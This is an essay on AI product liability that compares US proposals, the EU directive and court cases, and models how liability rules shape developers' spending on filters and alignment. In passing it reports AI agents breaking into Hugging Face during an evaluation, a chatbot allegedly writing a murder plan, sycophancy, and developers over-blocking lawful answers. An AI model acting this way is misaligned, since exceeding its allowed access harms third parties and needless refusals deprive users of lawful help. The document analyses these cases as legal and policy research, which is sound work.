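The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* in July 2026 as a model bill for state legislatures. It covers only general-purpose models that could cause death or other grave harm if they ran without meaningful human control. Such a model would be a product even if the developer provides it as a service, and its outputs would be attributed to the product whether or not anyone foresaw them. That would remove Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas, and a court would then have to decide whether the First Amendment allows a state to do so.

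The institute's draft also lists factors for judges to consider when deciding whether a model is defective, including whether a person could have stopped the model in time, how well the developer guarded the weights, and how rigorous and independent the testing was. Developers would have to keep their test results and logs for six years. If they couldn't produce them, the judge could assume that the missing records were unfavourable. That rule would help plaintiffs, who otherwise have to prove from the outside what happened inside a company.

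The European Union has gone further than either proposal, because its new Product Liability Directive is already law. Member states must apply it to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It lists software as a product, and its preamble names the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person has to show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume this when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

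Europe has a similar case to the mushroom one, though. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The directive's preamble keeps this rule by stating that information is not a product. So a European judge in a case about a chatbot's dangerous medical advice will have to decide, much as Conway did, whether to treat it as defective software or wrong information.

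| | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute's model bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Nearly all AI systems | Powerful general-purpose models | Products in general, including software |
| How a plaintiff shows a defect | A reasonable alternative design, at least for claims of carelessness | Existing state tests, plus control, security and testing | Less safety than a person is entitled to expect |
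| Harm beyond injury and property | Financial, reputational and emotional harm | Whatever state law allows | Medically recognised psychological harm; loss of non-professional data |
| Someone else alters the model | Developer not strictly liable for harm due solely to a change it could not reasonably anticipate | Developer stays liable unless it proves the change was unforeseeable and caused the harm | Whoever substantially modifies it can become the manufacturer |
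| Status | In committee since September 2025 | Proposal for state legislatures | Applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026 |

An early Chinese ruling went the other way. According to Chinese press reports, the Hangzhou Internet Court held in January 2026 that generative AI is a service, so its developer is liable only if at fault. A man had asked a chatbot about a university and got wrong information about its campus. When he objected, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be mistaken, and he sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The court rejected his claim, finding no fault and declining to treat the chatbot's promise as the company's. The ruling is weak authority on the injury cases because nobody was physically hurt, and an American product liability claim over the same facts would probably have failed for that reason alone.

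### What a sale leaves out

Even if every court agreed that a model is a product, product liability law would cover only some of the ways a model can do harm. Under the 1998 restatement, it applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute products commercially. Ramakrishnan analyzes several cases in which a developer's carelessness hurts someone without any such sale.

Theft can lead to harm from a model the developer never distributed. An employee might steal the weights of a dangerous model because the developer guarded them badly, and then use them to kill people. A foreign power might intercept the weights on their way to a government laboratory. A similar difficulty arises if a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release and gives it only to an outside tester, without checking whether the tester has a spy on its staff. Negligence law can reach all these cases because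 it doesn't depend on a sale.

For open weights, the answer may depend on the developer's motive. A company that gives its model away to gain a commercial advantage, for example by weakening a rival's paid product, has arguably distributed it commercially. A university that gives its model away out of principle probably has not, even though a teenager who downloads the model faces the same danger.

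Courts could extend the rule to cover gifts, but Ramakrishnan points out that product liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution. If the university is liable for giving away a defective model, so is a hobbyist who downloads it and builds it into a free app. The EU directive avoids this by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which protects the hobbyist but leaves the teenager without a claim.

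Internal use will probably be the most important gap, because developers now run their strongest models on their own systems before releasing them, and sometimes instead of releasing them. The independent evaluator METR has described how OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI had not sold those agents to anyone. The state complaints cite the incident, and Iowa's has a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The AI LEAD Act might not help a victim like Hugging Face, because its strict liability claim and its rule on alternative designs both refer to the time of "sale or distribution".

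California has let injured bystanders sue manufacturers since 1969, and Florida allows it too, so victims of the Florida State University shooting don't lose merely because they never used ChatGPT. But bystanders can have trouble proving a defect because some courts use the consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than its ordinary user would expect. When victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of the fertiliser in the bomb, a federal appeals court rejected their claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

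That test could produce odd results for a chatbot. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for killing him. If the allegations are true, the product did what its user wanted, so her expectations are the wrong measure of how safe it should have been for her husband. Ramakrishnan sees the same conflict in image generators, where a customer may want fewer restrictions than the person in the picture does. The European wording avoids the problem by referring to the safety that "a person" may expect.

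Product liability also focuses a jury on the finished model, although the fault may lie in what the company did around it. Michael Lines's lawyers allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week. To treat that complaint as a case for an "alternative design", a jury has to work out what different model longer testing would have produced. Other failures can't be restated as flaws in the model's design. If software flags a conversation, a tired reviewer dismisses it and the user then shoots someone, no change to the model would have helped.

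Plaintiffs can usually add a negligence claim in such cases, but the two claims can conflict. In 1998 a California appeals court held that a jury could not find a Chevrolet Blazer's design free of defects and also find that General Motors had designed it negligently. If a family brings both claims against OpenAI and the jury finds no defect in ChatGPT's design, that finding could weaken the family's negligence claim about the company's other conduct.

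## How would each class change spending on alignment and output control?

A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to prevent it, and how strong that reason is depends on which rules a court applies. The comparison below uses one set of invented numbers for all the classes. They don't estimate any real developer's spending or the harm its model causes.

### An illustrative example

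Suppose a developer can choose among four levels of safety. It can launch its model with no safeguards, add filters (a form of output control), combine filters with alignment training, or restrict the model so heavily that it refuses whole subjects, such as medicine and law, and drives away many customers. Expected harm is the average harm to users and strangers over a year. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

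| Safety level | Cost to the developer | Expected harm to others | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Filters | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Filters plus alignment training | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Heavy restriction | 70 | 15 | 85 |

Filters plus training is the best choice for society because it has the lowest total of spending and harm. Adding the training costs $20 million and prevents $30 million of harm. Heavy restriction would cost another $40 million and prevent only $5 million more.

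The developer, however, compares its own bills, and these depend on the liability rule.

| Rule | Closest class | None | Filters | Filters plus training | Heavy restriction | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Conduit | 0 | 10 | 30 | 70 | None |
| Liability for 40% of harm | Distributor | 40 | 30 | 38 | 76 | Filters |
| Strict liability | Manufacturer, on the strictest reading | 100 | 60 | 50 | 85 | Filters plus training |
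| Negligence, with filters plus training as reasonable care | Publisher sued by a private person; in practice, manufacturer sued over a design | 100 | 60 | 30 | 70 | Filters plus training |

An immune developer would buy no safeguards because they would save it nothing. The 40 percent row represents liability after notice. It assumes that people warn the developer about 40 percent of the harm and that the developer pays only for that part. Filters would then cost $10 million and save the developer $20 million. Training would cost another $20 million and save it only $12 million, although it would prevent $30 million of harm to victims. The developer would therefore buy only filters, and would do the same if it paid for any share of the harm between 20 and about 67 percent. Below 20 percent, it would buy nothing.

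Strict liability and negligence lead to the same level of safety but divide the cost differently. Under strict liability, the developer spends $30 million on safeguards and pays $20 million to the people its model still harms. Under negligence, it spends the same $30 million, but those people get nothing because it has taken reasonable care.

Negligence also requires the court to know what reasonable care is. If jurors accepted filters alone, the developer would install only filters. If they demanded heavy restriction, it would still choose filters plus training and pay for the remaining harm, because that would cost it $50 million instead of $70 million. So in this example only a standard that is too lax makes the outcome worse.

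### Reputation

Immunity doesn't remove every reason to be careful, because customers may avoid a chatbot with a bad reputation. Suppose filters bring in $15 million of extra revenue, and adding either training or heavy restriction raises that to $25 million. A fully immune developer now buys filters, because they earn more than they cost. It still doesn't buy the training, which would cost $20 million and add only $10 million of revenue.

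Now suppose the developer loses its immunity if it exercises any control over the output, much as the Prodigy ruling exposed services to liability for moderating. Filters would leave the developer $45 million worse off, because it would pay $10 million for them and $50 million in damages and gain only $15 million in revenue. Filters plus training would leave it $25 million worse off. Doing nothing still costs it nothing, so it does nothing, and the harm goes back up to $100 million. This is a worse result than under full immunity, although the rule sounds tougher.

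Liability for 40 percent of the harm works better when reputation is taken into account. The developer's net bill is $15 million with filters alone and $13 million with filters plus training, so it pays for the training. The $2 million difference is too small to rely on, but a partial liability rule may be enough where customers care about safety.

The value of a good reputation may depend on the liability rule. Ramakrishnan cites studies of other companies in which the bad publicity from a lawsuit deterred more than the damages did. He points out that plaintiffs who must prove carelessness have to investigate a company's internal decisions, while those who don't have less reason to. The early chatbot suits suggest that plaintiffs will investigate anyway. Adam Raine's family alleged that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market over the objections of safety staff, and jurors tend to award more when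 they think a company behaved badly.

Reputation is a weaker incentive if companies share it. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an AI accident as notorious as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry. A developer that prevented such an accident would bear the full cost of doing so, but its competitors would get much of the benefit.

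### When another company deploys the model

Customers often blame the company whose name is on the chatbot, even if another company trained the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically models a market in which one developer sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The firms, rather than the developer, bear the whole cost of accidents.

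The developer still spends something on safety, because agencies will pay higher fees for a safer model. But it may spend less than would be best for the industry, because it has to bargain for those fees and recovers only part of the benefit. Suppose that better training costs $20 million and saves ten agencies $3 million each. If the developer can recover only half of that $30 million, it won't do the training. The agencies would all gain by sharing the cost, but they negotiate separately with the developer.

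The developer's safety training is also worth more than any single agency's, because every agency benefits from it. In Tsoy's model, if there are enough agencies, the developer can do so much safety training that the agencies do none. This is a reason not to leave safety entirely to deployers.

Tsoy also finds that making the developer liable instead of the agencies gives broadly similar results, since the developer and the agencies can shift the cost through the fee. Higher fines for accidents increase safety spending but cut profits, which could slow adoption.

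These results concern frequent, fairly small errors, because Tsoy excludes catastrophes. They also assume that the agencies lose something when a chatbot goes wrong. If a chatbot's user attacks a stranger, the stranger has no contract with anybody, and the agency may lose nothing. Immunity for the developer is much harder to defend then. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law, in which anyone who could reduce a harm but would never have to pay for it tends to do too little to prevent it. The book's example is a human supervisor who approves an AI agent's last step and faces the blame, while the designer of the component that caused the error does not.

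### Damages larger than the company

The example so far has assumed a steady harm of $100 million a year without safeguards. Suppose instead that the harm would come from a single disaster costing $10 billion. The chance of the disaster in a given year is 1 percent with no safeguards, 0.5 percent with filters, 0.2 percent with filters plus training and 0.15 percent with heavy restriction. The expected harm at each level is the same as before, so filters plus training is still best for society.

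A developer with only $1.5 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss without safeguards is 1 percent of $1.5 billion, or $15 million. Its total cost would be $17.5 million with filters, $33 million with filters plus training, and about $72 million with heavy restriction, so under strict liability it buys no safeguards.

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes. Lawfare describes such a company's liability as effectively capped at what it can pay, so victims absorb the rest. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay in favour of strict liability, concedes that an AI system could do enough damage to bankrupt its maker many times over. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, calls for strict liability when a failure is too large for any victim, deployer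 or insurer to absorb. The threat of paying compensation is weakest for these failures because the developer could not pay in full, although the moral case for compensation is strongest.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a company in this position a better incentive. Under strict liability, extra care only makes the company less likely to lose everything, whereas under negligence, enough care lets it keep its assets even if the disaster happens. He adds that under negligence, unlike strict liability, a company's lawyers can tell its leadership that following best practice offers some protection against ruin.

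The example supports him, but only for companies of a certain size.

| Developer's assets | Choice under strict liability | Choice under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | None | None |
| $3 billion | Filters | Filters |
| $5 billion | Filters | Filters plus training |
| $8 billion | Filters plus training | Filters plus training |

No liability rule can make it worthwhile for the smallest company to spend $30 million to avoid an expected loss of $15 million. The same problem arises in Ramakrishnan's own example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2 percent risk of causing $200 billion in damage. A $200 million safety programme would cut the risk to 0.1 percent, and he says negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt it. But without the programme, the developer's expected loss is only 2 percent of its $5 billion in assets, or $100 million,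 which is less than the programme costs. Negligence liability could still lead it to adopt a $50 million programme that cuts the risk to 0.5 percent, if jurors would accept that as reasonable.

Ramakrishnan also worries about the period between a disaster and the verdict. A company that expects to lose everything has little to fear from a second accident, and might rush ahead with a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

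Trout doubts that insolvency is the main problem. He takes $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a bill of that size, but many start-ups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI. His figures are from mid-2025, and the leading start-ups have grown a great deal since.

He also points out that owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its assets. If the $1.5 billion developer expected future profits worth $6 billion, it would behave as though it had $7.5 billion to lose, and would choose filters plus training even under strict liability. The effect reverses if the company worries more about running out of money than about being sued, because spending on safety then makes failure more likely.

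Trout thinks the race for market share matters more than either. He asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents, and guesses not. His guess is only an intuition, but a believable one about people who think they are competing to build the most important technology in history. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) attributes the shortfall in safety spending to a combination of insolvency, the race and slow regulation.

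### Over-blocking

In the example, the cost of heavy restriction includes only the developer's lost customers, not the loss to lawful users, such as nurses and novelists who can't get an answer. A developer that pays for harm but not for unhelpful refusals will refuse too often.

Suppose the developer can tighten its filters after alignment training. This costs it $2 million in lost subscriptions and prevents $5 million of harm, but it also blocks lawful answers worth $12 million to the people who wanted them. Under strict liability, the developer tightens the filters and saves $3 million, while society loses $9 million. Under negligence, it has no reason to tighten them if it is sure a court would accept the looser setting. If it thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that a jury would call the looser setting careless, tightening becomes cheaper.

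A negligence rule reduces over-blocking but doesn't eliminate it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer pays whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it may train the model to "clam up" far more often than is good for its users. He accepts that legal costs and mistaken verdicts would cause some over-blocking under negligence too, and suggests that judges dismiss weak claims early.

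Writing for FIRE, a free speech group, Tone (2026) makes the argument more forcefully in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* He cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Because developers can't review every reply in advance, he expects them to protect themselves with crude tools that block whole subjects. He predicts they would first block practical help, such as identifying a cavity, choosing chemicals to clean a bathroom or fixing a leaky roof.

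The prediction is plausible, but few of the lawsuits have reached judgment, so nobody knows how developers would react to losing them. Competition between developers also limits over-blocking, but less for subjects that few customers ask about, and not at all if every developer fears the same lawsuits.

Over-blocking can also happen inside an answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) warns that rules focused on accuracy may push companies towards bland, low-risk answers and away from dissenting views. Someone asking about a disputed period of history might get a reply that is correct in every sentence but leaves out the dispute.

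### Benefits the developer can't charge for

The liability rule can also determine whether a developer launches a product at all. Suppose the model in the example would earn $40 million before safety spending and damages. Under strict liability, the least the developer can pay for those is $50 million, so it doesn't launch. Under negligence, it pays $30 million, so it launches and makes $10 million.

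If nobody else benefits, strict liability gives the better result, because the model costs society $50 million and is worth only $40 million. But if the model also brings $30 million of benefits that the developer can't charge for, such as free users detecting illnesses early, society would gain $20 million from the launch, and strict liability would prevent that launch. This is Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence. He thinks it is especially strong for foundation models, because a technology with so many uses is likely to benefit many people who never pay for it.

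Supporters of strict liability, including Shavell and the law professor Gabriel Weil, answer that the government should subsidise useful activities directly. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy, however large, wouldn't change how the model answers medical questions, because the developer would still save on damages if the model refused them. Only a subsidy for answering such questions would help, and he doubts that a legislature could design one.

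Weil also argues that negligence covers only the precautions a developer failed to take. If a model behaves dangerously in a way that no known precaution could have prevented, he thinks negligence does not cover the decision to release it. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because a court can find that releasing something so dangerous was itself careless. He reports that in the cases he found, every developer argued that it had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

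### Reasons not to look for flaws

The example assumes that the developer knows how dangerous its model is, but a real developer has to find out, and liability can make that expensive.

Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a one in five chance of exposing a flaw. The flaw would do $30 million of harm if left unfixed, and a $10 million fix would reduce that to $5 million. The average cost to society is $6 million without the test and $5 million with it, so the test is worth running. A strictly liable developer would bear these costs itself, so it would run the test. But the test report would also prove that the company knew about the flaw. If that led jurors to triple the damages for the remaining harm, the developer's average cost with the test would be $7 million, and it would save money by skipping the test.

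According to *Operational Agency* (2026), plaintiffs can generally use a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses to prove what it knew. Ramakrishnan explains that testing records can help a developer show it was careful, but they also give plaintiffs evidence of what caused the harm and grounds for punitive damages. Under strict liability, plaintiffs would no longer need to prove carelessness, but evidence that a company knew about a danger would still increase what jurors awarded.

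Makers of other dangerous products face the same temptation, but regulators can often force them to test and report. Ramakrishnan finds the problem more disturbing in AI because no comparable regulator exists and the companies that build the newest models have most of the expertise needed to understand them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that developers who volunteer information about their safeguards attract more scrutiny and criticism than those who stay quiet, which discourages disclosure.

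Records of work on accuracy and safety can also help a developer defend itself. OpenAI pointed to its accuracy work in *Walters* and its safety work in *Raine*, which it couldn't have done without records. This makes testing more attractive where liability depends on reasonable care than where it depends only on what the company knew. Under the second standard, for example, a public figure suing for libel would have very little evidence of malice against a developer that never checks what its model says about people.

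### Designing around the legal test

Developers can also change the model itself to suit whatever legal test a court will apply. Henderson and colleagues describe several ways this could go wrong.

If Section 230 protects only text that other people wrote, a developer has a reason to build a model that mostly quotes, even if a model that explains things in its own words would be more useful and less likely to repeat something harmful. But a developer that quotes to avoid libel suits may face copyright suits instead, which Section 230 doesn't block. The more a model relies on particular passages, the harder it is to defend the copying as fair use.

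If a developer is liable for every false accusation, it may train the model to say only nice things about people, or nothing at all. That would protect people from invented convictions, but it would also hide real ones, such as a sexual predator's.

A test based on reasonable reliance encourages developers to warn users. Telling users not to trust a chatbot is cheaper than making it trustworthy, and the developer can then argue that nobody reasonably believed its output. Warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters*, but Google did not win an early dismissal in *Starbuck* despite its warnings.

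Henderson and colleagues also see a problem with retraining. A company that keeps correcting its model with new examples reduces the harm but creates evidence that it knew what the model could do. Courts could reduce this problem by treating a deliberate refusal to find out what a model can do as equivalent to knowledge. They do so in some other areas of law, but usually only when the defendant avoided learning a specific fact.

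### Why courts may reward filters more than alignment

In the example, a court can see equally well whether the developer has installed filters and whether it has done alignment training. Real courts would find the filters much easier to assess, because a filter has an installation date, a list of blocked categories and a log of what it caught. A plaintiff's expert can also show that a competitor's filter would have stopped the reply that caused the harm.

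A model's disposition is a tendency that the developer estimates by running many test conversations. Two experts can choose different tests and reach different conclusions, and neither can point to the part of the model that makes it flatter people. *Operational Agency* lists robust safeguards, human oversight and the choice of training constraints as concrete evidence of care, so alignment work can count. But a developer can more easily prove that it trained the model on certain examples than that those examples changed how the model behaves with a user in distress.

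If jurors gave credit only for precautions they could check, installing filters would count as reasonable care. The developer in the example would install them for $10 million, owe nothing for the remaining harm, and have no legal reason to spend another $20 million on training. Society's total cost would be $60 million instead of $50 million.

Liability after notice also favours filters because people complain about particular sentences, which filters can block quickly. Suppose filters cut the harm that people report from $40 million to $10 million, and the harm nobody reports from $60 million to $40 million. Adding alignment training then cuts reported harm to $5 million and unreported harm to $15 million, so most of the benefit of training goes to people who never complain. Total harm at each level is the same as before, but a developer that pays only for reported harm now faces total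 costs, including its spending on safeguards, of $20 million with filters and $35 million with filters plus training.

Treating the developer as a manufacturer does more for alignment, because a design claim is about how the product tends to behave. The sycophancy suits against OpenAI, for example, concern a model's tendency, and the update that OpenAI withdrew gives the plaintiffs some evidence of a safer design. If a developer has never trained a better-behaved version, a plaintiff has to show that a training method would have worked, which is much harder than showing that a filter would have.

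The difference matters most for dangers that nobody has seen yet. A filter catches what its designers anticipated, while a well-aligned model might also behave well in situations they didn't foresee. Filters can also hide a problem in the underlying model by stopping the small failures that would have revealed it to the developer. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, argues for using liability against catastrophic risks, but its author concedes in the comments that companies might respond by eliminating the small warning incidents while doing little about the catastrophic ones.

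When a developer releases a model's weights, its filters don't cover the downloaded copies, so alignment training is the main safeguard that goes out with the model, though users can remove it. A court that expected every developer to have filters would therefore discourage open release. But Ramakrishnan points out that the need to prove causation encourages developers to release weights. Victims may be able to identify the model from the developer's logs if the attacker used its API, but they may never find out which model the attacker used if it was a downloaded copy.

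## What happened when other industries' liability changed?

The last example used invented figures to show what a calculating company would do. Economists have measured how real companies, mostly medical device makers, behaved when their legal risk rose or fell. Other researchers have studied how online services respond to complaints about their users. None of these businesses is much like a chatbot company, but their behaviour gives some idea of whether liability makes companies more careful and what other effects it has.

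### Insurance bills and research budgets

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product liability, research and development, and innovation*, studied large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. They used each firm's spending on liability insurance as a measure of its legal risk and compared it with the share of revenue the firm spent on research. Liability raised research spending by about 15 percent at average levels of risk but reduced it at very high levels. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products to avoid design defect claims.

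This gives some support to the idea that liability makes companies more careful. But a firm that invents a lot may also make riskier products and pay more for insurance, which would produce much the same pattern. Much research spending also has nothing to do with safety.

A later study by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared American states that had limited malpractice claims against doctors with states that had not. Medical device patents were 14 percent lower in states with these limits, according to *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016), and the drop was clearest in fields where patients sue often, such as surgery and orthopedics. As the Cato Institute summarizes it, Galasso and Luo's explanation is that doctors in these fields adopt new technology largely to protect themselves, so they have less reason to buy it when their risk of being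 sued falls.

The doctors are in a similar position to deployers. A hospital that expects to pay for its chatbot's mistakes should be willing to pay more for a safer model, which gives the developer a reason to build one. So shielding deployers could weaken the developer's incentive even if the developer's own liability stayed the same.

According to another Cato Institute research summary, after American regulators moved some devices into a less strictly controlled class, safety improved most at the larger firms, which could not use bankruptcy to escape damages. This fits the claim that the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company with few assets, though the leading AI developers are now large enough to pay most claims short of a catastrophe.

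### Suing the supplier of a five-cent part

Liability can also change whom a company is willing to sell to. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines a case from the early 1990s that looks much like the relationship between a foundation model developer and its deployers.

Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. In the late 1980s surgeons found that its implants were breaking up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer in the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from selling it for this use. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

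DuPont had long sold its materials to device makers with a warning that they had to judge medical safety for themselves, but it now refused to supply anyone making permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning also left that market. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others wanted the buyer to promise to cover their legal costs and to prove it had the insurance or assets to do so.

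Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a simple model. Suppose buyers' maximum prices for a unit of material are spread evenly between $0 and $100. A supplier with no production costs makes the most profit by charging $50, and half the buyers accept. If each sale brings an expected legal cost of $40, the most profitable price rises to $70 and only 30 percent accept. Once the expected legal cost reaches $100, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves. It loses very little by leaving if it has many other markets.

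They took 46,645 American patents for medical devices, with application dates from 1985 to 1995, and compared implants with other devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants, where patients had sued over failures. Patenting in the remaining implant categories fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. It fell more for American inventors than for foreign ones, who could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States, so a general loss of confidence in implants is a less likely explanation. DuPont's own polymer patents did not fall, so the decline was among its customers.

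In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of raw materials from most of these claims, as long as they had no part in designing, testing or making the implant and the material was not defective. Implant patenting recovered four or five years later. Galasso and Luo treat this as only suggestive evidence of the law's effect, because device makers had also been looking for other suppliers. They estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but the estimate doesn't fully account for the injuries some of those devices would have caused.

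The case shows that a company selling one general input to many industries may stop supplying a small, risky one, even if it expects to win in court. Galasso and Luo say the same could happen in AI. A developer might earn very little from a start-up that offers advice on medicines and decide that keeping it as a customer isn't worth the risk of being sued alongside it.

However, nobody showed that DuPont's polymer was faulty, while a model's tendency to flatter people comes from the developer's own training. DuPont also knew little about how its customers used the material, whereas a developer that sells access through an API can monitor the traffic. An exemption like the one in the 1998 act would therefore divide responsibility between a developer and its deployers much as the component rule in *Garcia* does.

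### When patients sue the maker

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, then looked at suits against the device makers themselves, using data on 45 leading firms between 1995 and 2020. Sixteen of the firms were defendants in 37 mass litigations, which together included 215,483 individual cases, according to their shorter summary.

During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, the defendant was about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the category at issue. The drop was about half as large for other firms that sold the same kind of device. Neither group slowed down in other categories, patenting didn't fall, and new products picked up again soon after the litigation ended.

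One reason for the delay is that if a company redesigns a product while patients are suing over it, the patients' lawyers may use the change as evidence that the old design was defective. A developer that retrains its model during a lawsuit has the same worry, and developers retrain models far more often than device makers redesign hip implants.

Devices released during and after litigation seemed safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with them, and defendants filed more safety-related patents during the suits, although this increase disappeared afterwards. Galasso and Luo had no figures for how many patients used each device, so they could measure how serious the reported problems were but not how likely a patient was to have one.

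A firm might be slow to launch products because it was already in trouble, and patients might sue it for the same reason. Galasso and Luo therefore used two sources of change in the number of lawsuits that were unrelated to a firm's troubles. The first was a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that protected devices from most state claims if they had passed the strictest federal review. The second was a reporting system that American regulators ran from 1999 to 2019, in which makers of about 100 kinds of device filed 5.8 million problem reports that the public could not see. Both tests supported the main result and gave a larger estimated slowdown than the simple comparison.

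Firms with more public reports were more likely to face litigation, but extra reports in the hidden system did not affect that likelihood. Most evidence of how a chatbot affects its users is in the developer's logs, which are also hidden from the public. If lawsuits follow public information, developers have a reason to keep incidents quiet as well as to prevent them.

The study is the best evidence that liability brings both delay and more care. Its most reassuring finding, that the delay stayed within one product category, is the least likely to hold for AI. A company that makes hip implants and pacemakers can hold back a new hip implant and still launch a pacemaker. If a developer holds back a new model because of lawsuits over suicidal teenagers, programmers and translators have to wait for it too. The developer could instead release the model and make it refuse more questions about distress,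 but liability would then worsen the model's answers rather than delay its release.

### Taking it down to be safe

Copyright law has tested liability after notice on a very large scale. Since 1998, American online services have been protected from copyright claims over their users' material if they remove it promptly when a rightsholder complains. A service can owe up to $150,000 for each work it wrongly leaves up, but it owes next to nothing for wrongly removing material because it is very hard for the user to sue.

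Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, interviewed or surveyed nearly three dozen services and senders of copyright complaints. Most of the services said they removed material when they weren't sure whether a complaint was valid, and four removed everything they received a complaint about. One company with a review board for difficult cases called each refusal "betting the company". The law lets users object and have their material restored, but hardly any do. Several services said users knew little about copyright law and could not judge the risk, and one said users were too afraid.

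The team also drew a random sample of 1,826 requests from more than 108 million that companies had deposited in a public archive over six months of 2013. They judged 28.4 percent questionable. About one in 25 targeted material that didn't match the work at all. One notice about a song by the singer Usher targeted a film called *House of Usher*. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, 70 percent were questionable, but one person had sent more than half of the sample. Without her requests, 36.8 percent were questionable.

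Many of the questionable takedown requests raised only a possible defence or failed to identify the work clearly, so granting them was not necessarily wrong. But Google was acting on 97.5 percent of requests in 2016, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, so it must have granted most of the questionable ones.

Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that nearly all the notices in the sample went to Google, which had helped pay for the research. Urban and colleagues acknowledge the first point, but say that neither funder saw the results before publication. Their interviews, which covered many other services, produced similar findings.

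Smaller experiments tested the services directly. In 2004 a Dutch digital rights group posted a famous nineteenth-century essay, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers and then sent false complaints about it. Seven removed it. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021), which lists this and similar studies, warns that people who care about free expression ran many of them and that hardly anyone has measured how often services leave unlawful material up. In a laboratory experiment on the same list, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec found that an independent appeal, which the platform had to pay for if it lost, made correct decisions more common. That suggests services remove too much because only leaving unlawful material up costs them money.

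These studies describe one system and do not compare it with an earlier one, so they can't show how much the law itself increased removals. They do make it likely that a developer facing liability after notice would often suppress a true statement about someone who complained. The harm would also be harder to see, because a user whose video is removed usually learns about it and can object, while someone who asks a chatbot about a builder and gets a vague answer doesn't know that anything is missing.

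### Leaving a market

In March 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which removed some of Section 230's protection for sites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. Craigslist, the classified advertising site, closed its whole personals section within days. It told users, "We can't take such risk without jeopardizing all our other services", according to TheBlaze's *Craigslist pulls personal ads section after Congress passes new sex trafficking law* (2018). Reddit banned several sex-related forums within hours of the vote, according to Reason's *Hours After FOSTA Passes, Reddit Bans 'Escorts' and 'SugarDaddy' Communities*. *The Impact of a Bad [Flawed] Internet Law* (Lane and Olanrewaju, 2025), a report for a campaign group that opposes the law, describes how other platforms removed lawful sexual material or shut down.

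Like DuPont, Craigslist had a small part of its business that had become a danger to the rest. It closed that part, including everything harmless in it. The timing and Craigslist's own statement make this one of the clearest cases of a change in liability causing a company to withdraw. It acted before any court had applied the law. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, found that three years later prosecutors had used the new offence only once.

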